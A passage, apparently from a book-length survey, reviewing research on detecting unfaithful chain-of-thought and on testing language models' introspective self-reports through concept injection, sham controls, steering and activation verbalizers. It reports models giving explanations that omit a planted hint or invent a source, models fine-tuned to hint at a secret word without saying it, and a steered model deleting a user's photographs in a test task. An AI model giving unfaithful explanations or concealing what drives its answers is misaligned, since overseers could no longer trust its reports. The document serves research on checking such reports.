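Here h_{ℓ,t} is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the final layer. To read an activation h, the lens converts it with this table and then treats the result as a final-layer activation:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step rescales the numbers as the model does before it produces a token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. This is an approximation, because the rates are averages and hold only for small changes. The lens also works one token at a time, so it works poorly for a word such as "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

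Wang and colleagues estimated the table from 1,000 passages of ordinary text, without labelled explanations. The table gives every word its own direction at each layer. For example, the cosine of the angle between an activation and the direction for "check" shows how strongly the activation disposes the model to say "check".

### From labelled pairs to a classifier

Wang and colleagues gave each question and its chain of thought to two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the activations as each model read the text. They divided every chain into five phases of equal length and averaged the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses within each phase. They then took questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, and calculated the average difference at each layer ℓ and phase p:

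Δ_{ℓ,p} = average over questions of (faithful activation − unfaithful activation)

Both chains answer the same question, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of the question's subject matter. Without the subtraction, the detector could gain accuracy just by recognising algebra, because 77 per cent of the algebra chains in FaithCoT-Bench are labelled "faithful", compared with 60 per cent of the biology chains.

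In FaithCoT-Bench, each of four models answered each question about once, so the two chains in a pair almost always come from different models. The contrast may therefore also include differences in the models' style and ability.

The method then describes each difference in words. From a list of 2,048 words, it keeps the few whose directions are closest to Δ at each layer and phase. Wang and colleagues call these words anchors. On BonaFide, the anchors that mattered most included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess".

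For a new chain, VERITAS measures how similar the activations are to the anchors and summarises the results in three ways. The Map gives a weighted average of the similarities at each layer of the network and phase of the chain. For Qwen3 on BonaFide, the similarity peaked around layers 22 and 23 of 36 in faithful chains, but near layer 17 in unfaithful ones. The Profile gives each anchor's average similarity over the places where the method selected that word. The Dynamics record whether the similarities keep changing in the same direction across successive phases and layers.

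A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, combines these features:

P(faithful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β·x))

The list x holds the features, and training chooses the weights β. A chain counts as faithful if the probability is above 0.5. With all three kinds of feature, x contains 554 numbers for Qwen3, but the biology part of FaithCoT-Bench has only 161 chains. A classifier could easily memorise so few examples, so training penalises large weights. Wang and colleagues also tested each chain with a classifier that had not been trained on any chain for the same question.

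### How well VERITAS predicts the labels

The table compares VERITAS with the alternative that did best on average for each model. For Qwen3, that was answer tracing, which follows how token probabilities change along the chain. For Llama 3.1, it was an ordinary probe on the chain's last token. The figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Collection | VERITAS, Qwen3 | Answer tracing, Qwen3 | VERITAS, Llama 3.1 | Last-token probe, Llama 3.1 |
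|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.852 | 0.631 | 0.884 | 0.740 |
| Algebra | 0.765 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| Logic | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.622 |
| Misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.625 |
| Biology | 0.641 | 0.545 | 0.621 | 0.558 |
| Mean | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.737 | 0.644 |

The results on biology are the weakest. Given equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful biology chains, VERITAS would misclassify more than a third. The VERITAS figures may slightly overstate its performance, because Wang and colleagues report the combination of features that scored highest.

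VERITAS did much better than language models that judged the chains by reading them, which averaged 0.575 and 0.502, but those models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, on the same task using FaithCoT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.782 on a measure of how often it rated a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, for which guessing would give 0.5. On the same measure, VERITAS averages 0.765 with Qwen3 and 0.706 with Llama 3.1 over the four parts of the benchmark. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4o-mini score pools all the chains, but it suggests that VERITAS has no clear advantage over a stronger language model that reads the chains.

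Wang and colleagues also tested whether VERITAS works on material it was not trained on. When they took the anchors from one part of FaithCoT-Bench and retrained only the classifier on another, balanced accuracy was 97 to 99 per cent of its usual level. Reusing the classifier as well lowered this to 88 to 90 per cent.

These percentages make the transfer look better than it is. If the usual balanced accuracy is 0.72, a detector that guessed at random would keep 69 per cent of it (0.5 / 0.72). A detector that keeps 89 per cent scores 0.64, so it has lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1 and applied to Qwen3 kept 81 to 89 per cent, depending on how finely the researchers matched the two models' layers, which is a balanced accuracy of about 0.56 to 0.60.

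### Why VERITAS is not a consistency check

VERITAS's classifier uses only the activations. It detects activation patterns typical of faithful chains but doesn't compare them with the chain's text, as a consistency check must. Wang and colleagues did plot the chains' words alongside the activations, and the two moved more similarly in faithful chains, especially near the end, but they did not make this similarity a feature of the classifier.

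The activations also mostly come from a model that did not write the chain. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the chains in FaithCoT-Bench, and Llama 3.1 wrote about a quarter of them. Suppose two models write the same chain for the same question, but one works through the steps while the other settles on the answer first and makes up the steps afterwards. Qwen3 would have the same activations when reading either copy, so VERITAS would give both the same score, although only one is faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) points out that faithfulness is a relationship between an explanation and the particular model that gave it. In most chains, VERITAS must therefore be detecting something about the text that shows up when another model reads it.

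*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares two views of each sentence in a chain of thought, both taken from the model that wrote it. For the first view, the detector traces which internal features contributed to a few important tokens, and a neural network condenses the result into a list of numbers. The second view is the average activation over the sentence. The detector links the sentences into one graph for each view and calculates the distance between the two graphs. Training reduces this distance for faithful chains and increases it for unfaithful ones, using the same kind of margin penalty that Li and colleagues used for pictures and their labels.

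The detector correctly classified 69 to 78 per cent of chains written by Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the subject, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for a language model that judged the text. The detector transferred poorly between algebra and other subjects. Both of its views are made of activations, so it compares two internal measurements rather than comparing the meaning of the sentences with the computation.

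### Where the labels come from

A detector learns any consistent mistakes in its labels, just as a classifier trained on matched pairs learns habitual misreports. Suppose annotators label 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful chains, and mislabel 20 of each because they trust fluent writing. On a benchmark with these labels, a detector that reproduced the annotators' judgements exactly would score 1.0, although it would be right about only 80 per cent of the chains. It would rank above a detector that was right about every chain, which would score 0.8.

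#### Labels based on a planted hint

Each question in BonaFide comes with a planted hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a user's opinion or a fake error message. The collection keeps only chains whose answer follows the hint, so the researchers know something about what caused each answer. A chain is faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or credits the answer to an invented source. Of the 1,016 chains in VERITAS's test, 87.5 per cent are unfaithful.

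Labellers still have to decide whether a chain acknowledges the hint, and different methods of deciding give different results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains from a similar experiment, in which hints had changed the models' answers. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" classed 74.4 per cent as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to examine the remaining chains raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer or just mentioned in passing, classed 69.7 per cent as faithful.

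The two methods disagreed most on hints meant to elicit sycophancy. On these, Sonnet rejected 883 chains that the panel method had accepted, and accepted only two that the panel method had rejected. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of method also affected which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

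BonaFide's labels also depend on the chain's visible statements about the hint. The anchors "text", "provided" and "statement" may score highly on BonaFide only because faithful chains refer to the material supplied with the question.

#### Labels based on reading

The labels in FaithCoT-Bench have a weaker basis. Shen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the reasoning inside the model, so they had two experts look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps, one-sided treatment of the options and unexplained changes of mind. The experts labelled each chain separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or were unsure, and discarded any they could not resolve. Their final agreement was very high, between 0.81 and 0.97 after correction for chance, partly because they had discussed and discarded difficult cases. They could also agree about a text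 without knowing what the model computed.

One labelled chain answers a question about what "coma" originally stood for. It traces the word to a Greek term for deep sleep, concludes that it stood for no phrase, and picks the correct option. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. That reversal is hard to find in the text, and the text could not show whether the model had used the etymology.

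Annotators also tended to label chains unfaithful when their answers were wrong. Angdembay and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the unfaithful labels in FaithCoT-Bench belong to chains with a wrong answer. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696 on their ranking measure, higher than any of the automatic text and probability measures they tried. GPT-4o-mini did better, but its score fell from 0.830 on chains with correct answers to 0.679 on chains with wrong ones. Probes trained on chains with correct answers did little better than chance on chains with wrong answers, and vice versa.

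VERITAS's results on FaithCoT-Bench combine correct and wrong answers, so some of its success may come from detecting mistakes. This cannot explain its results on BonaFide, where every answer is wrong.

#### Labels made to order

An easier way to get labels is to tell a model the answer and ask it to write a justification. Angdembay and colleagues did this with seven open models, and a probe could distinguish the made-up justifications from genuine solutions in all of them. But probes trained on these justifications, which had the cleanest labels, failed on the chains that people had labelled. Probes trained on chains where a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned did somewhat better. In Llama 3.1, they scored an average of 0.616 across layers on the human-labelled wrong answers, but in Qwen 2.5, probes trained on the same kind of maths problems were no better than chance.

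### Comparing an explanation with a decoded state

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares the content of an explanation with what can be decoded from the model. It uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The first step leads from *Persona* to Ingmar Bergman, and the second from Bergman to Sweden. Bergman is the bridge between the two steps.

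The model first answers the question and then explains its answer. A second language model extracts the name that the explanation gives for the director. The researchers then decode the first model's activations at the last token of "Persona" in a range of layers, where earlier work had found that models identify the bridge. They use Patchscopes, a tool that copies an activation into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words. If the decoded text contains the name from the explanation, the explanation counts as faithful.

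This separates faithfulness from correctness. If the model had wrongly identified Federico Fellini as the director of the Bergman film, an explanation naming Fellini would be faithful but false. An explanation naming Bergman would be true of the film but unfaithful to the model if only Fellini appeared in the activations.

Bhan and colleagues tested four models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The largest, Gemma-2-27B, answered 22.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Its explanations were faithful for 68.8 per cent of its correct answers and 60.2 per cent of its wrong ones. For Mistral-7B, the faithfulness rates were 51.1 and 32.6 per cent.

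Failure to find the name is hard to interpret. Even when the models answered correctly, the right bridge appeared in the decoded text only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, for example by associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. An explanation that mentions Bergman would then be unfaithful, even though it is factually correct. But Patchscopes may also have failed to decode a representation of Bergman that was present in the model.

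Finding the name shows that the model represented Bergman, but the model may still have reached "Sweden" by the shortcut, just as a probe can recover carries that a model does not use when adding. The score also covers only what the explanation mentions. If a hint pointed to Sweden and the explanation left it out, the explanation would still pass as long as "Bergman" appeared in the activations.

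Bhan and colleagues also used these results as labels for training simple probes, so people did not have to judge the explanations. On the two-step questions and two text-classification tasks, the probes detected faithfulness with F1 scores of 61.1 to 74.5 per cent. (F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the target cases and is usually right when it reports one.) In Gemma-2-27B, the direction that a probe learned for two-step questions partly matched the one for news articles but pointed partly away from the one for legal documents. Different kinds of unfaithful explanation may therefore not share a single internal pattern.

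### Predicting the model's answers to related questions

A behavioural test needs neither labels nor activations. If an explanation reveals how a model makes a decision, it should help an observer predict what the model will decide in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

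In one task, a model reads a description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees this decision and predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient, who might differ only in age. It makes one prediction without the first model's explanation and another with it. If the explanation is that age was decisive, the second prediction should be better.

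The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. The cases in a pair generally differed in one or two details. Five models acted as predictors. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women,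 it chose to swerve.

The gains could have come from any plausible explanation, whether or not it reflected the model's own reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, explanations from a model with no access to the first one's computation produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

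The test can underrate a faithful explanation because some models answer the same question differently on different occasions, and no explanation would let an observer predict this variation. Qwen3-32B's explanations produced a gain of 35.6 per cent, but even a perfect predictor of its most likely answers would have achieved only 77.8 per cent.

The test can also pass an explanation that misdescribes the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to similar sums, although it does not compute them that way. The results are averages, so they do not show whether any particular explanation is faithful. The gain also varies by subject, from 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. The models had no obvious reason to hide how they made these decisions, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations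 would be as informative from a model that had one.

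## Separating what the internal state shows from what the visible text shows

Someone who sees only a model's words can often describe the model about as well as it describes itself. Mayne and colleagues found this for explanations of decisions, and it can also be true of reports of internal states. Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the ocean, bread or music while it worked on an unrelated task, then asked it to choose between two topics. At the higher steering strengths, the model chose the right topic in 88 to 97 per cent of trials. But it did equally well when Ferrara switched off the steering and had it reread the transcript, because it had talked about the ocean or bread in its steered answers.

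A learned consistency check that only compares topics has the same weakness, because researchers could learn as much by reading the visible text.

### Controls for guessing, damage and reading

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined several controls that other researchers had mostly used separately. The simplest is a sham run, which repeats the whole procedure without changing the model. Suppose a model reports a change in a share H of the altered runs and a share F of the sham runs. Its balanced accuracy is

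(H + 1 − F) / 2

A model that always reports a change therefore scores only 0.5. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Before its training as an assistant, the open model Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought about as often in altered runs (about 40 per cent) as in sham runs (42 per cent).

A model that passes this test may be responding to general damage rather than to a particular state. Researchers therefore add random vectors as well, usually of the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that equal length makes the test too easy. A random vector lies mostly outside the directions the model uses, so it disturbs the output less than a real vector of the same length. Ferrara instead adjusts the length of each random vector until it changes the model's next-token probabilities as much, on average, as the real vector does.

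To measure how much the visible text reveals, researchers can remove the added vector, keep the transcript unchanged and ask the question again. If the model reports correctly in a share s of trials with the state present and a share t from the text alone, the state adds s − t to its accuracy. That difference was about zero for Llama's reports about the ocean and bread. A second model can also judge from the transcript. A more accurate judge makes the test stricter, so Ferrara recommends using the best of three: an unaltered copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on such transcripts.

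Ferrara asked eight open models of at most 15 billion parameters whether anything had altered their computation, and none answered better than chance. In the largest set of runs, which used two of the models, an altered run received a higher detection score than a sham run 50.07 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The study used only the weakest of the three recommended judges, and only one model had properly matched random vectors. Neither shortcut affects the conclusion, because the models had already failed to distinguish altered runs from sham runs.

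This negative result could also come from a test too insensitive to detect any change. To rule that out, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, and it correctly classified 100 altered and 100 sham runs that used directions absent from its training. The original Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence after a real change. Ranking runs by that confidence separated altered from sham runs with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance. The stated confidence therefore contained some information about the change that the yes-or-no answer did not.

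### Concept injection

The best evidence that models can sometimes report an internal state comes from concept injection, which Jack Lindsey introduced in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

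v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added this vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer. Nothing in the conversation mentioned bread. The model succeeded only if it named the right concept and said that it detected a thought before writing the concept's name. The required order excludes models that learn about the injection by reading their own answer. For example, one model wrote "amphitheaters" while denying that it detected anything, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

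Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The models usually didn't report weaker injections, and with stronger ones the injected concept dominated the answer. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

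In 100 sham trials, the production models never reported an injected thought. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random vectors produced detections only when they were much longer, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

With a 20 per cent success rate and no false alarms, the balanced accuracy is 0.6. A positive report is informative, but a denial is only weak evidence that there was no injection. In 100 altered and 100 sham trials, there would be about 180 denials, of which about 80 would be wrong.

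The result also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of positive answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only two of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

### What else could produce a "yes"

#### Loss of confidence

Injection might simply make a model less confident in its answer. When asked about injected thoughts, an undisturbed model gives "no" a much higher probability than "yes", so any loss of confidence moves its answer towards "yes". The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* reports signs of this in 14 open models. Injection moved answers to "Is the Earth flat?" towards "yes", and in several models it moved answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no". On average across the models, injection moved answers about injected thoughts no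 further than answers to the factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions.

Lindsey's control with unrelated questions could have missed this, because it counted answers. Let d be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only possible answers,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose injection raises d by 3. If d starts at −10, as it might when the question is whether the Earth is flat, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005 to 0.09 per cent, which is too small a change to notice in the visible text. If d starts at −1, the probability rises from 27 to 88 per cent.

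In another test from the blog post, the question names a concept, such as the ocean, and the injected vector represents either that concept or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. The matching vector did not move the answer towards "yes" significantly more than the unrelated one in any of the 14 models.

But loss of confidence does not explain every result. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked where the change was. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the models could not use their own text as a clue. A model that had only lost confidence would pick the right word about 10 per cent of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models picked the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials. When the researchers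 injected random vectors of the same length instead, the models did worse than chance.

Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so these rates are probably higher than for concepts in general. False alarms depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama-3.1-8B named a position in 87 per cent of sham trials.

#### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

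Models often detect that something has changed but cannot identify what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Of its 4,733 specific wrong answers, 75 per cent were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to it.

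Correctly naming an injected concept may not show that a model has access to its internal state. A vector for "bread" makes that word more likely whatever the question is, so a model that has just written "the thought is about" may add "bread" without having identified anything. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measures this effect in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61 per cent of concept injections, compared with 9 per cent of random injections and none in the sham trials. It named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials, less than the 8.7 per cent in which steering alone produced the name.

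Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether models would report other implausible things under injection. At many layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in another model as often as in itself. At one of the better layers, where it reported injected thoughts clearly more often in itself than in another model, it still said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The framing of the question therefore explains some, but not all, of its positive answers.

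#### Mistaking strange text for a strange state

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell a change in their activations from a change in their instructions. In some trials, they injected a concept into the activations. In others, they instead put statements such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B could answer only that someone had altered its thoughts or that nothing had happened, it often classed the odd prompts as altered thoughts. When it could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, it performed near chance. Gemma-3-27B could not tell injected concepts from odd prompts either.

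Singh and colleagues conclude that these models detect irregularities in general and do not inspect their own states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change still counts as introspection if the change causes the report and the model does not infer the change from text. They disagree partly about what "introspection" means. Under either definition, a report of an altered state is of little use for checking self-reports if an odd prompt can produce the same report.

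A model may also use the text alone to succeed at tasks that seem to require access to its activations. In one such task, researchers measure a model's activations as it reads sentences about everyday conduct, sort the measurements into two groups, and ask the model to predict the group for a new sentence after seeing some examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple probe predicted the groups about as well as the model did, using only the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. In a related version, the groups reflected whether a sentence described wrongdoing. When the researchers replaced this distinction with an arbitrary one that was equally present in the activations, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common group.

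### Injected pain that models do not report

Ferrara's pain study, published in November 2026, applied nearly all these controls to a state that matters for AI welfare. Each model worked through 120 neutral tasks. Ferrara added a direction for pain, sadness or fear, or a random direction matched for disruption, at every token of the task and the answer. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model what had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing.

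The model answered the question twice from the same transcript, once after Ferrara reran it with the direction added to the earlier tokens and once with no direction added. Ferrara repeated this with three wordings of the question and four strengths of the direction.

Ferrara tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a version of the smaller one with an adapter that removes its trained habit of denying feelings. With three emotions, three wordings and four strengths, this made 108 combinations. In 106 of them, there was no task in which the model named the emotion with the state present but not from the text alone. The other two had one such task each. If the true rate were p, the probability of finding none in 120 tasks would be (1 − p)^120, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 2.5 per cent. Ferrara can therefore rule out rates much above 2.5 per cent in each of the 106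 combinations, but cannot show that the rate is zero.

The larger Qwen2.5-32B never named pain. Without an adapter, it answered in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed, whether or not Ferrara had steered it.

#### Asking while the state is present

In these trials, Ferrara had switched the steering off before the model wrote its report. To test whether this was why the models didn't name pain, Ferrara ran further trials with the pain direction active throughout the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original research on this direction, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports.

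At a higher steering strength, one model named pain far more often, but two more controls show why this is not evidence of self-knowledge. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each reader named pain. In the middle column, the steered model judges a neutral passage by someone else. In the last column, an unsteered copy judges the steered model's answers as if someone else had written them.

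| Model | Steered model, about itself | Steered model, about a neutral passage | Unsteered model, about the steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, denial removed | 2.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, denial removed | 3.9 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Llama named pain in over a third of its reports about itself, but it did so just as often when judging a neutral passage, because steering had affected everything it wrote. Most reports at this steering strength were too garbled to contain a usable answer, so a judge model had to classify them, and the comparison could miss a modest amount of real self-knowledge.

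The last column also shows that a text-only control can easily underestimate how much the text reveals. When Ferrara showed the models their own steered answers and asked about their own state, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials at this strength. When an unsteered model judged the same kind of answers as someone else's writing, it found pain in 15 to 79 per cent of trials. The answers contained clues that the models didn't report when asked about their own state, so a researcher who used only the first control could mistake a model's use of those clues for access to its internal state.

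#### What the reports left out

The pain state was still present when the models answered, since a probe could separate it from sadness almost perfectly. When Ferrara removed the direction but left the altered text in place, the same kind of probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 58 to 77 per cent. Probes therefore need a text-only control too, because one that scored 77 per cent might be detecting only the words.

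Ferrara removed all textual clues when training adapters to report the state. Every transcript contained the answer the model had given without steering, so the text was identical whether the added direction was pain, sadness or nothing. The adapters' perfect score on held-out tasks therefore had to come from the activations. Untrained models given the same transcripts never named an emotion. A learned consistency check could be tested the same way, by pairing one transcript with several different states.

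The trained reporters did not gain a general ability to describe themselves. Ferrara trained further adapters on six directions and tested them on five others. Llama named none of the new states correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B named them in at most 6 per cent of trials with the wording used in training. Qwen always called sadness "pain", the most similar state it had learned. Training may therefore have created new associations between particular vectors and particular words.

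Qwen2.5-32B was also far more likely to delete the user's photographs instead of switching on a desk lamp when steered toward pain, the unreported state, than when steered toward sadness. Without steering, it never deleted them. When the other button did nothing, however, the unmodified model deleted the photographs equally often under pain and sadness, about 56 per cent of the time.

In another version of the task, the harmful button was described as relieving the model's pain. After Qwen2.5-7B pressed this button, it named pain in 15.2 per cent of reports from the transcript alone, but in only 5.8 per cent when Ferrara added the pain direction again. The model was getting the idea of pain from the description of the buttons, and the pain direction made it less likely to name it. Without the text-only control, readers might have mistaken the 5.8 per cent for rare but real reports of the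 internal state.

#### Why silence is weak evidence

A model can fail to report a state that affects its choices, so a report that doesn't mention a state is not evidence that the state is absent unless researchers have shown that the model would report it if present. Researchers had not shown this for pain in any of these models.

Some failures to report an internal state come from training. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma-3-27B uses to refuse requests, its detection of concepts injected at moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in sham runs. Later layers then suppressed those odds.

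However, trained denial does not explain the absence of pain reports. With the denial removed, Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering "nothing" under one wording, but it chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90 to 96 per cent of trials under every condition, including sham runs, so its answer still barely varied with the condition.

The results also differed by concept. When Ferrara examined the probabilities behind the answers, adding a direction for calm raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability for "calm" more than for any other option in up to 55 per cent of tasks, against about 9 per cent expected by chance. Directions for joy and the ocean had similar effects, but those for pain and sadness never did. A model that passes a test for reporting calm may therefore still fail to report pain.

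These findings do not show that the models were in pain and hid it. An external probe can detect a pattern that the model never uses as a representation of its own state, and steering may produce activations that do not occur in ordinary use. The study also covers only two model families and no models above 32 billion parameters.

### Tools that describe activations

A tool that describes activations, like a self-report, can be right because the answer was in the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such tools on questions that earlier researchers had used to show that the tools work. One was Patchscopes, which Bhan and colleagues used to look for the name of a film's director. The other was Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations. A typical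 question was about the currency of a country mentioned in the text.

As a control, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six subjects.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

On average, neither tool did better than a model that read only the text, so these questions can't show whether the tools provide any information beyond the text. The tools may still have used the activations.

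A tool that isn't given the text can still work out roughly what it said from the activations, then answer from its own general knowledge. Researchers call this explanation "text inversion". Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the original words from one layer's activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary model. That model matched or beat LIT on four of the six subjects.

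To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and taught facts about them to the target model, whose activations the tools would read. The tools apparently guessed their answers from the people's names. When a person's country and tastes fitted stereotypes about the name, LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time, but this fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names. When both the names and the facts were pure fantasy, both tools scored zero on every question.

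In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the describing model, but not the target model, on the fantasy facts. The tools still gave the "right" answers, which could not have come from the target, in 12 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the tool and the question. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but a tool that reported only information held in the target would have had no basis for an answer.

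#### The secret-word test

The natural language autoencoders described earlier have passed a stricter test. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used four open models, each with a verbalizer already trained to describe its activations. They fine-tuned three copies of each model, each to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then applied the original verbalizers to these copies without further training.

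The three copies received the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would describe all three copies the same way. Instead, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. At one token in a prompt to Gemma-3-12B, for example, the verbalizer's description mentioned the moon for the first copy, ships for the second, and snow, ice and weather for the third.

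Text inversion cannot explain this difference, because the text never changed. The activations must have contained information about the secret word, and the verbalizer must have used it. This test parallels Ferrara's training with identical transcripts, but it checks a tool instead of a self-report.

The autoencoders may have succeeded where LIT and Patchscopes failed because their task was easier. "Moon" is a common word that every verbalizer has learned, and fine-tuning had made it central to everything the model was doing. The fantasy facts were new to the tools, and the target model may not have represented them clearly at the layers the tools read. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same tools.

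A verbalizer can find the secret word and still get other parts of its description wrong. The description that correctly mentioned ships also included wrong guesses about what the model was about to write, such as "opposite of a boat" or "smallest unit of transportation".

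## Testing whether the report and the behaviour have the same cause

An accurate self-report may not be grounded, even if it does not depend on the visible text. For example, fine-tuning a model to pick risky gambles may separately teach it to describe itself as a risk-taker, and it might keep describing itself that way if someone later removed its tendency to pick them.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention changes a model's state and also produces a correct report of it, but by a route that does not pass through the state. They compare this to a person who correctly says they are using a mental shortcut only because they have read that most people use it. Whether a report depends on the state matters most in unfamiliar situations. Training cannot supply a ready-made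 self-description for every situation, but a report that depends on the current state has a better chance of staying accurate.

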